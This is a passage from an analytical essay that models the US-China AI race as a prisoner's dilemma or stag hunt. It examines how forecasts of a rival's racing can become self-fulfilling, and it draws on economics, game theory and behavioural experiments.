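| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, because building is better for you whatever the rival does. In the suicide race, not building is always better. If the rival builds, you lose everything anyway and building wastes another unit, so a forecast that the rival will build is no reason to build. The safety-or-suicide race is a stag hunt, in which your best choice is to do what the rival does.

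Grace says these numbers are made up. If only the chance of doom varies, the third game becomes the arms race when that chance is below 45% and the suicide race when it is above 90%. The forecast of what the rival will do affects the better choice only between those values. When the chance of doom is 50% and the rival builds with probability *r*, building is worth −1 − 5*r* on average and not building is worth −10*r*, so building is better if *r* is above 20%. In this stag hunt, building can therefore be better even if the rival will probably hold back, so showing that the AI race is a stag hunt isn't enough to show that anyone should hold back.

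Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. One of her cases sounds like a strong argument for racing:

- An unaligned AGI, one that doesn't share its makers' goals, has only a 7% chance of causing doom. It has another 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre.
- Your rival has a 5% chance of turning a mediocre outcome into a bad one, and a 5% chance of spoiling a utopia. You wouldn't do either.
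- The rival is putting everything into capabilities. If you do the same, you have a 50% chance of finishing first, but if you put everything into safety, you have no chance.
- Half of your safety work also protects the rival's system.

Yet in her model you should put everything into safety. You will lose the race, but the winner's system will be halfway to full safety, which is worth more to you than the chance of winning.

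A rough calculation shows that this result depends on how bad you think a rival's victory would be, however safe its system was. Suppose utopia counts as 100 and extinction as 0, and an unaligned system turns out as well as utopia if it causes neither doom nor a lock-in. If both players race, the average outcome is about 86.3, almost regardless of who wins. If you work only on safety, the average is about 90.5. But if the rival's victory would itself be a further loss to you of more than about 8 points, racing flat out is better than working only on safety. Someone who fears a Chinese victory as much as Aschenbrenner does would put that loss far above 8 points.

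Grace describes friends who answer her, roughly, that even if a race very probably ends in death, so much is at stake in the few happy worlds that it matters who controls them. She replies that this seems complicated and that she'll need to work it out on paper. She doesn't think her models are very good, only better than the intuitions people use to support racing.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

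*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026 by someone who teaches philosophy, contains a more general model. It has three quantities:

- *W* is the gain from winning with an AI that the winner controls. The loser loses the same amount.
- *D* is the size of the loss to each side if the winner loses control of its AI.
- *q* is the probability that this happens.

The post assumes that if both sides race, each is equally likely to win. It also assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so that only the winner's AI matters. If nobody builds, nothing changes. Our average payoffs are then:

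| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We show restraint | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| We race | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

If both sides race, we are as likely to gain *W* as to lose it, so only the risk of doom remains. Racing is always better in the right-hand column, because restraint there means losing to the rival without making anyone safer. Racing is better in the left-hand column only if (1 − *q*)*W* > *qD*, or equivalently *q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that crossover and a stag hunt above it.

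If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI catastrophe. It concludes that, on the lab leaders' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms. That doesn't quite follow, because someone who puts the chance at 10% is past the crossover only if he thinks doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and the post doesn't report that either man has compared the two.

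### Adding a forecast of the rival

A short extension of the post's model shows how likely the rival must be to race before racing is the better choice, a question the post doesn't address. Let *r* be the forecast probability that the rival races, and suppose for now that our choice doesn't affect it.

1. If we race, we gain (1 − *q*)*W* on average when the rival holds back and nothing when it races. Either way we bear the risk of doom. Racing is therefore worth (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.
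2. If we hold back, we lose nothing unless the rival races. Restraint is therefore worth −*r*[(1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*].
3. Subtracting the second from the first, we should race if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than (1 − *r*)*qD*.

The left side of this condition is the competitive benefit of racing, which either gives us a chance of winning or spares us a certain defeat. The right side is the risk of doom that our racing adds. It contains 1 − *r* because, in this model, our racing adds risk only if the rival would have held back.

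If *W* = 10, *D* = 50 and *q* = 0.3, the left side is 7 and the right side is 15 × (1 − *r*), so racing is the better choice only if *r* exceeds about 0.53. The next table shows how this threshold changes with *D* and *q* when *W* stays at 10.

| Chance of losing control (*q*) | *D* = 10 | *D* = 50 | *D* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | always race | always race | 82% |
| 20% | always race | 20% | 92% |
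| 30% | always race | 53% | 95% |
| 60% | 33% | 87% | 99% |

The cells marked "always race" are prisoner's dilemmas, where the forecast is irrelevant. Elsewhere it matters, but often less than the other numbers do. In the middle column, raising *q* from 20% to 30% moves the threshold from 20% to 53%. Two officials who agree that China is 40% likely to race would disagree about what to do because one of them trusts his engineers slightly more, and a better forecast of China wouldn't help them.

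### Hunter Ash's case for an inescapable race

The post quotes a contrary argument that Hunter Ash published in 2026. Ash describes himself as about as far from an "AI safetyist" as possible, but he argues on the safety camp's terms. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation deters each from using them. Ash says that, on the safety camp's view, a country can't build AGI without using it, because "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that doesn't build AGI therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and it loses for good if its rival builds AGI in secret and keeps it under control. Ash concludes that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", and he thinks a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

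The post's answer to the 50% figure is convincing. The crossover is at 50% only if doom is as bad as winning is good, and most people think extinction is considerably worse than that. The post also disputes the contrast with nuclear weapons. It gives illustrative payoffs for two countries that could each strike back after an attack. A country gets 0 if neither strikes and −2 if it strikes first unprovoked. If the other is going to strike anyway, it gets −4 by striking too and −5 by refraining. These payoffs also make a stag hunt, so nuclear peace depends on expectations about the other side, much as restraint in AI would.

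But Ash's fear of losing matters more than the post suggests. The post is right that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad losing is, because the crossover only settles whether to race against a rival who holds back, and nobody loses to such a rival. How much we should worry about a rival who might race does depend on it. If losing means a loss of 30 while winning still gains 10, the threshold for *r* in the main example drops from 53% to 36%. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but a country that fears losing more needs more reassurance before it holds back.

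Secrecy matters for the same reason. If the two countries have signed a treaty, *r* is the chance that the other is cheating. With the original numbers, a country should keep its side of the treaty if it is at least 47% confident that the other is doing so. If the harm from losing is set at 30, the threshold rises to 64%. According to the post, verification and assurance are the hard part. That is quite a large concession to Ash, whose remaining claim is that nobody could provide enough of either. Whether anyone could depends on inspections and intelligence services, and the payoffs determine only how much confidence inspectors have to produce.

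### When joining makes the race more dangerous

In the model so far, a country that is sure its rival will race should race too, unless doom is certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a similar objection to their own view. The objection is that if the opponent is racing anyway, most of the dangers of a race exist whatever one does, so joining adds only a little risk and greatly reduces the chance that the opponent comes to dominate.

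We can use the same numbers to work out how much joining can raise the risk of doom before it becomes the worse choice. Suppose the rival is certain to race. If we stay out, we lose 7 on average from defeat and 15 from the risk of doom, or 22 in total. If we join, winning and losing cancel out again, leaving an average loss of 50 times the new chance of doom. Joining is therefore worse if that chance exceeds 22/50 = 44%, a rise in *q* of more than 14 percentage points. In general, joining a certain race is worse than staying out if it raises *q* by more than (1 − *q*)*W*/*D*. If doom were as bad as 500, any rise above 1.4 percentage points would make joining worse.

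A second racer could easily add that much risk. When a rival is close behind, the leader has a reason to cut its own tests. The loser's AI might be dangerous too, and the post's writer accepts in the comments that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, restraint may be the best choice whatever the rival does. If the two systems each have an independent 30% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. Joining then raises the risk by 21 points, well over the limit of 14.

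A smaller rise in risk doesn't rule out joining, but the rival must be more likely to race for joining to be the better choice. If joining a racing rival raises *q* by 0.1, the threshold for *r* rises from 53% to 80%. Many forecasters would call a race "likely" at 60%, which is enough to justify racing at the lower threshold but well short of the higher one.

These thresholds treat *r* as fixed. If restraint makes an opponent less likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, we need two values of *r*, one for if we race and one for if we don't. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if we do and 50% likely if we don't. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 7 − 15 = −14.3, and restraint is worth 0.5 × −22 = −11, so we should hold back. An official who averaged the two forecasts into a single figure of 70% would get −12.9 for racing and −15.4 for restraint, and would race, because the average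 leaves out the effect of our choice on the rival.

### Other models of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, teams choose how much effort to put into safety, which slows them down. A team that puts in less is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), summarises the results as showing that competitive pressure and knowing too much about a rival's progress both make disaster more likely. Even an accurate forecast of the race can therefore be dangerous, because a team that knows it is just behind also knows that dropping a few precautions would put it in front.

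In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, disaster can't be much worse than defeat. In their most hostile case, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit in their model of when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's self-interest. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be greater than 1. A country that races has a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a country that pauses has none but is less likely to win. In the most hostile version, a country that loses gets 0 if there is no catastrophe.

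Their appendix gives separate thresholds for pausing when the rival pauses and for pausing when it races. For two evenly matched countries in that version, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the first threshold is a *C* (the harm from catastrophe) of about 1.6 and the second is about 8.9. Below 1.6, both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between the two thresholds, which they call Trust, each country should do what it expects the other to do. If *C* is 4, for example, a country should race if it thinks its rival is at least 69% likely to race.

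In the world called Subversion, the leader pauses because it is very likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both sides did the same thing, the formulas produce this result for any *C* up to about 3.9. The leader can then be certain that the laggard will race and still do best by pausing. The argument "They will race, so we should" fails for the leader, even though the forecast is true, because the leader is so far ahead.

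Uncertainty about the technology also favours a pause. Doubling it in the evenly matched case lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed helps a country less when it can't be confident where the finish is. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and government summits from 2023 onwards as signs that people see loss of control as increasingly harmful, which would move countries towards a pause. They concede that the strategic space for a moratorium currently looks limited.

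In the formulas, a country that "pauses" can still win, and when both pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence. "Pausing" here therefore means developing slowly and carefully, so the model is less informative about an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence. The leader is also willing to pause while a laggard races only if it expects to win anyway.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who favour racing. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, then a country that builds it invites a pre-emptive attack, would face a system stronger than its own army if it lost control, and gives enormous domestic power to whoever runs the project. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both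 race, while a side gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for cooperating alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but then cooperation would always be best and neither side would need to trust the other.) With these payoffs, racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than 89% likely to race.

They also describe a case in which a country should race despite a serious risk to everyone. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will. The United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, since either would end its independence. A 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance, so it builds.

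This example depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose instead that extinction is *k* times as bad as Chinese domination, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. The expected harm is 0.1*k* from building and 0.2 × (0.1*k* + 0.9), or 0.02*k* + 0.18, from not building. Building is then better only if *k* is below 2.25. But if China were reckless enough to have a 50% chance of losing control, building would be better however large *k* was, because the United States would prevent as much extinction risk as it created. This makes the strong assumption that an American system would reliably stop the Chinese one.

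Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. They don't think governments need to be that selfless to cooperate. If AI development carries a real risk of war or loss of control, each side would prefer that neither builds it, and one can promise to hold back if the other does too.

In most of these models, the rival's expected conduct affects whether racing is the better choice in some cases but not in others. The models differ greatly in how strong the forecast must be to justify racing. The table uses each model's own illustrative payoffs, or the examples above for models that have none, and treats *r* as fixed.

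| Model | Racing pays if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, with racing alone cut to 3 and mutual racing to 1 | 0% |
| Grace's safety-or-suicide race | 20% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, with *W* = 10, *D* = 50, *q* = 0.3 | 53% |
| Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched, with *C* = 4 | 69% |
| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 89% |

These five figures are not estimates of the same quantity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, yet their payoffs give 0% here, and they warn readers not to put much weight on their numbers beyond the order they come in. We can identify the game from that order alone, but to use a forecast in a stag hunt, we also have to know *how much* we prefer one outcome to another. Anyone who says that a rival's 60% chance of racing justifies racing is therefore making a claim about the size of the payoffs, even if they don't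 state it.

### What winning is worth

*W* is probably the hardest of these numbers to agree on. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that *W* could be larger than *D*, because a winner might use all the reachable resources of the universe for its own values, while doom "just" kills everyone. The commenter doubts that real decision-makers think like this, but suggests a more personal motive. If superintelligence cures ageing, a leader who gets it quickly may live more or less forever, but may die first by waiting. The poster replies that government officials aren't taking life extension into account, although heads of AI companies very well might be.

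This complicates modeling a country as a single player. A 70-year-old president and a child have different stakes in a ten-year delay, and a single value of *W* for America hides that difference. Katzke and Futerman similarly worry that the few people who controlled an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too. A large gain for those few might therefore be a loss for most of the country.

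The commenter also thinks that most people in charge of a superintelligence would produce quite a good future in the long run, and that a rival who shares many of our values probably wouldn't wipe us out. This makes losing less bad. If losing is less bad than winning is good, and the chance of doom is very low, the model produces what the post calls a Deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Neither side then needs a forecast of its rival to justify racing, or has any reason to regret the race.

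The essayist Gwern asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what a winner would do. Suppose the United States gets AGI a year or two before China. The Chinese government now knows that AGI is possible, can copy or steal much of the method, and has strong reason to hurry. The United States could try to sabotage Chinese projects by hacking, bomb them, sell China the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until China catches up. Gwern challenges advocates of racing to say which of these they expect, and why a government wouldn't choose something easier when the time came. He doesn't consider asking the AGIs for a plan a serious answer, because they could only suggest the options the government has already refused to carry out.

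He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against Hitler. Once it was obvious that Germany had no real rival project, the Manhattan Project's leaders should have asked what they would do after they succeeded. By building the bomb, the United States made sure that the Soviet Union would want one. Gwern observes that John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow at once could in theory have preserved the American lead, but that it was never going to happen.

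So *W* depends partly on a forecast of what one's own government would do. Suppose that winning would be worth 10 if the winner used its lead ruthlessly, but that America probably wouldn't, so winning is worth only 2 on average. If China would be equally hesitant, the harm from losing is also 2, and the threshold for *r* in the main example rises from 53% to 91%. If China would use its lead fully, the harm from losing is still 10, and the threshold is about 76%. Gwern's question therefore doesn't defeat the argument that America must race to *prevent* a Chinese victory, but it weakens the argument for anyone who isn't prepared to say what an American victory is for. A purely defensive race also needs better evidence that China is racing.

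### Equilibrium as prediction and as advice

All these models use equilibria, combinations of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. People often treat an equilibrium as a prediction of what the players will do and then as advice to each of them. The statistician Joseph Kadane and his colleague Patrick Larkey objected to this in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) and again in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983). They thought the search for "solution concepts" had blurred the difference between describing how people play games and advising them how to play, and that this confusion made both the predictions and the advice worse.

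They were Bayesians, who treat probabilities as a person's own degrees of belief. Levi (1998) summarises their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. A player should choose the action with the best average result for her, given how likely she thinks each of the other players' moves is. But no rule of rationality determines what those probabilities should be. What the others want and believe, and whether they're rational at all, are empirical questions, so she should use whatever evidence she has about them.

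The game theorist John Harsanyi replied, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that this throws away valuable information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, that is evidence about what they'll do. Even when they aren't completely rational, game theory can help a player form sensible expectations about them.

Harsanyi's reply works well for a prisoner's dilemma. If we knew that China's payoffs had that form and that its leaders were rational, we wouldn't need to know anything else to predict that it would race. But in a stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so we can't predict which will occur just from knowing that everyone is rational. We'd also have to know which game the Chinese leaders think they are playing, which depends on their own estimates of *W*, *D* and *q*. And since they would be trying to predict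 us too, their choice might depend on what they thought we believed about them. Banks and colleagues, who take the same approach as Kadane and Larkey, say that the probability of an opponent's action is usually the hardest input to obtain.

Two governments with the same payoffs can therefore both reason correctly and still reach an outcome that no equilibrium predicts. Suppose both accept the main example, with its threshold of 53%. The first thinks its rival is 30% likely to race, so it holds back. The second thinks the first is 70% likely to race, so it races. Each has made the best choice given its forecast, but the second is racing alone when it would have preferred mutual restraint, which it could have had by holding back.

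## Forecasts that help bring the race about

If the two governments in the last example had believed the same published forecast, they would have made the same choice, and the number in the forecast could have determined which one. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it becomes true, or more likely, because people believe it and act on it.

### From a bank run to an arms race

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named the pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so when enough customers believe the rumour and queue for their money, the bank fails. Each customer may have acted sensibly, because someone who expects the others to withdraw their savings does best to withdraw hers first. Merton points out that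 predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, doesn't alter its orbit.

War is another of his examples. Two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones of its own. The stockpiles grow, and in the end the expectation of war helps to cause it. An AI race could start in the same way. Suppose both governments are in the stag hunt of the earlier example, where racing is the better choice if the rival is more than 53% likely to race:

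1. American officials think China is 40% likely to race, so they hold back. A respected institute then publishes a forecast of 60%.
2. The officials believe it, and the United States starts to race as a precaution.
3. Chinese officials, who may never have read the forecast, notice that American laboratories are skipping tests. They become almost certain that the United States is racing, so China races too.
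4. The institute cites China's conduct as proof that it was right.

Merton calls the result of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "reign of error", because the prophet can always cite what happened as proof that he was right. His definition requires the original belief to be false, but the institute's forecast may have been a reasonable guess and still have made the race more likely.

It is hard to tell afterwards whether a belief described the facts or produced them. Merton's best evidence concerns American trade unions, whose white members kept Black workers out on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Many Black workers were unemployed after the First World War, and since the unions wouldn't admit them, they took the jobs that strikers had left. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared. The equivalent experiment in AI would be for one country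 to slow down visibly and see whether the other followed, but both are afraid to try it.

Merton thought somebody has to abandon the original belief to break the circle, but he doubted telling people the truth would be enough. Later in the essay he credits banking reforms, including federal deposit insurance, with stopping the runs. A depositor who will get her money back whatever the others do has no reason to join a run. Inspections might do something similar for AI if they exposed a racing rival early enough for the other side to catch up. In the example, a country that holds back alone loses 7 units from defeat and 15 from the risk of doom. If inspections halved the loss from defeat, the threshold would rise from 53% to 70%, and the institute's forecast of 60% would no longer start a race.

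### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of influence made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, explains that Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered in 1954 that a public prediction can still be correct if the forecaster allows for its effect. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can change what happens, from private ones, which affect nothing.

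Suppose a race is 50% likely if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing one moves that probability 60% of the way towards the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls this kind of response "drift". If the forecaster publishes *f*, the probability of a race becomes 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × *f*.

If she publishes 80%, the probability rises to 68%, so her forecast was too high. If she revises it to 68%, the probability falls to about 61%, and if she publishes 61%, it falls to about 56%. Her revisions approach 50%, which is the fixed point, the only forecast that equals the probability that results from publishing it.

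Her first forecast raised the probability of a race by 18 percentage points. It also made her look more accurate, because her error was 12 points instead of the 30 it would have been if nobody had listened. A forecaster with a lot of influence can therefore exaggerate badly and still appear fairly accurate. If each forecast moved the probability all the way to the number she gave, every forecast would be correct and her record would be no evidence of skill.

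Simon showed why a correct public forecast exists in a much wider range of cases. On a square graph, the published forecast runs along the bottom and the resulting probability runs up the side, both from 0% to 100%. A forecast is correct wherever the curve relating the two meets the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve can't start below the diagonal or finish above it, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal.

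The argument also covers forecasts that make the predicted event less likely, which Merton calls "suicidal" prophecies in a footnote. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example is a traffic service that reports an empty road, which then fills with drivers. People who publish frightening scenarios about AI often hope for this effect. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* includes a rule in which more extreme forecasts move the probability further towards 50%. Under that rule, if a race would be 90% likely without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 90% reduces the probability to 64%. A forecaster who published the fixed point, about 78%, would be right and would also have made the race less likely.

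Simon's proof fails if the curve jumps. Suppose governments that read a forecast of 53% or less grow complacent and race 80% of the time, while those that read a higher forecast become alarmed, negotiate, and race only 20% of the time. Then no forecast is correct, because the chance of a race can only be 80% or 20%, and forecasting either one produces the other. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related limit in a model of a whole economy, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

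Even when a fixed point exists, a forecaster has to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently find accurate predictions without knowing in advance how people will respond, even if a small change in the prediction can cause a sudden jump in the response. The algorithm learns from many cases, such as patients whose predicted risk of heart disease affects their treatment, and it can randomise its predictions. Nobody can run the AI race repeatedly to see how governments react to different forecasts, so its forecaster would need to know their response in advance.

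### Two opposite forecasts that both come true

A stag hunt can have more than one fixed point, meaning a forecast that comes true when published. If both governments believe the published forecast and race only when it exceeds 53%, a forecast of 54% produces a race and one of 52% produces restraint. Only forecasts of 0% and 100% are exactly correct, and each is correct only if the forecaster publishes it.

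Real governments don't follow forecasts this closely. Suppose that, whatever the forecast says, there is a 20% chance that both will race and a 20% chance that both will hold back. In the remaining 60% of cases, they will act on the forecast.

| Published forecast | Governments that follow it | Resulting chance of a race |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | hold back | 20% |
| 50% | hold back | 20% |
| 60% | race | 80% |
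| 80% | race | 80% |

When a forecast influences whether a race happens, a forecaster who publishes a 20% chance of a race and one who publishes an 80% chance can both be right. Forecasters normally test themselves by calibration, which means checking that events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Both forecasters would pass this test, so the one who published 80% would never learn from her record that publishing 20% would have been just as accurate and would have prevented most of the races.

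Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a position to an echo chamber, because the evidence the forecaster collects never challenges her belief. They distinguish learning, which fits a prediction to the world as it is, from steering, which moves the world towards the prediction. Perdomo shows that a prediction can be accurate without being useful. In one of his results, a predictor passes every test of calibration but explains none of the variation in outcomes, although other predictors would have done much better.

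A public forecast can make an outcome predictable if people believe it. The payoffs in a stag hunt don't determine which of the two outcomes will occur, but a forecast that both governments believe can. *Una reconsideración de la teoría de las predicciones sociales* similarly concludes, using a general model, that a correct public prediction can be possible when a correct private one isn't, if everyone concerned tracks forecasts and fully believes the forecaster.

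Whether the 80% forecast is self-fulfilling depends on the payoffs. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than 89% likely to race, so governments that accepted those payoffs would respond to an 80% forecast by holding back. Forecasts also lose their influence if governments have other reasons to race. If there were a 60% chance that both would race regardless of the forecast, no forecast of restraint could be correct, and officials who understood this would race too.

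The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* presents the extreme version of that view. It argues that the winner's supremacy would be so great that both sides are compelled to race even if the chance of catastrophe is high, and that it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares it while only the winner gets the prize. If so, no forecast could change the decision to race. But a country's own risk of extinction is no smaller because others share it, so the country still has to count that risk. Sharing explains why a country might care too little about the harm to *other* countries, but it doesn't turn every race into a prisoner's dilemma.

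### What experiments show about labels and expectations

People playing for money respond to what they expect of each other, and a single word can change what they expect. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported the best-known demonstration in "The Name of the Game" (2004). American college students played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters called it the Wall Street Game for some students and the Community Game for others, but kept the rules and payments the same. In the first round, about a third cooperated in the Wall Street Game, compared with about two-thirds in the Community Game. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots, also found a large effect. Each experiment had only a few dozen players, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

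People who knew the players failed to predict which of them would cooperate, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. An analyst who forecasts an AI race from the character of the Chinese government, or of a particular chief executive, could be making the same mistake.

The name might have made players want to cooperate or changed what they expected of their partners. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested which in "Social Framing Effects" (2012), with a game called either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. Players again cooperated more under the friendlier name, but the difference vanished when only one player had a choice or when the players moved one after the other. The researchers concluded that the names change what players expect of each other. In effect, the name is a forecast that both players have read, and each knows the other has read it.

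Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr measured how people respond to such beliefs in "Are People Conditionally Cooperative?" (2001). They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A student could keep a token or put it in a common pot, where it paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens and produced 1.6 for the group. Each student filled in a table with the amount she would give for each average contribution the others might make, from 0 to 20.

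Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, though usually a little less than the others' average. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Most of the rest gave more as the others' contributions rose, up to a point, and then gave less. In money terms the game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma, so students who cared only about money would have ignored what the others gave. A table of payoffs in money or military advantage may therefore understate how much a forecast affects conduct, because people also care about fairness and about not being the only one to make a sacrifice.

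In more recent experiments, people play a simplified AI race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version in which two companies repeatedly choose between Safe, which moves a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe, which moves it by 1.5. The race has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front takes a prize, but the more often a company has chosen Unsafe, the more likely it is to have a setback that wipes out all its earnings.

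*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the experiment with human players, and its title states the main finding. It also calculates that two companies that always choose Safe earn 59 each on average. If both always choose Unsafe, each earns 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, which is less than 59 once the risk of a setback exceeds about 13%. The paper's figures imply a prize of 100. With that prize, a company that had to pick one policy for the whole race would be in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk was between about 13% and 51%, and in a stag hunt when it was between about 51% and 92%. The company's expectations of its rival should therefore matter most when choosing Unsafe is very dangerous.

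The finding about falling behind suggests another way a forecast could speed up a race. A government may react both to how likely its rival is to race and to reports of how far ahead the rival is. An exaggerated account of a Chinese lead could then make American developers careless, even if everybody already knew that China was competing. But the finding concerns a player's position in a game, and it doesn't show what would happen if someone stopped calling the game a race.

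*Humans Are More Diverse* found that frontier language models follow more extreme policies than people do when playing the game. Simulating thousands of governments with a language model would be a cheap way to study an AI race, but the results could be a poor guide to how real governments behave.

The students in these experiments played for small sums, mostly against strangers, and had almost nothing to go on except the name of the game. Governments have intelligence services and decades of experience of each other, so a label should affect them less. Unlike the students, they also have rivals at home who will punish them for looking weak. Role-playing exercises are closer to how governments make decisions. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), races developed between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states.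 Such exercises show that people who take on these roles often race, but they can't easily show whether the players already had the idea of a race before they began. The student experiments make it plausible that talk of a race affects officials, but they don't show how much.

### Did the talk run ahead of the facts?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that race rhetoric could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could discourage careful discussion of safety and start the race it described. An analysis from Chatham House, a British think tank, similarly argues that once people assume AI development is a race, they have little room to question the race or ask whether winning it in this way would be good for everyone.

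Chatham House also criticises the indexes that rank countries by their progress in AI. Some governments have made climbing these rankings official policy, although the scores can be fairly arbitrary. One index weighted its ten indicators equally, so having a national AI strategy counted as much as the share of the population using the internet. Such a ranking gives officials a position to lose, and the experiment on falling behind suggests this could matter.

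In the United States, the forecast of a race has become an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. If American politicians cut rules for this reason, and Chinese officials take the cuts as evidence that America is racing, the forecast has begun to bring about the race it predicts.

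Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest claim about the facts in his later chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", where he says that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, largely agree. They see less secrecy and weaker control over technology than in the nuclear arms race, and add that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Even the American government has been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its export controls and allowing sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, to China.

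Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare this with past exaggerations of foreign threats by groups that had inside information and something to gain. The comparison is a reason to check the industry's claims, but it isn't evidence that they are false, because a company can also profit from a real threat.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba among the established firms that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and cites a report that its chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. DeepSeek has described AGI as its goal since its early days. The Chinese government said in a 2017 plan that it wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Rendall and colleagues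 themselves cite a news report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

A company's ambition isn't national policy, and a government can want to lead an industry without putting speed above caution. But China's public silence about superintelligence is also weak evidence that it isn't racing, since a government with a secret project would keep quiet too. And China may want to go faster than its spending and results suggest, because it has had trouble getting advanced chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh also grants that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He disputes what people say China is doing, and he could be right about that even if such a lasting advantage is possible.

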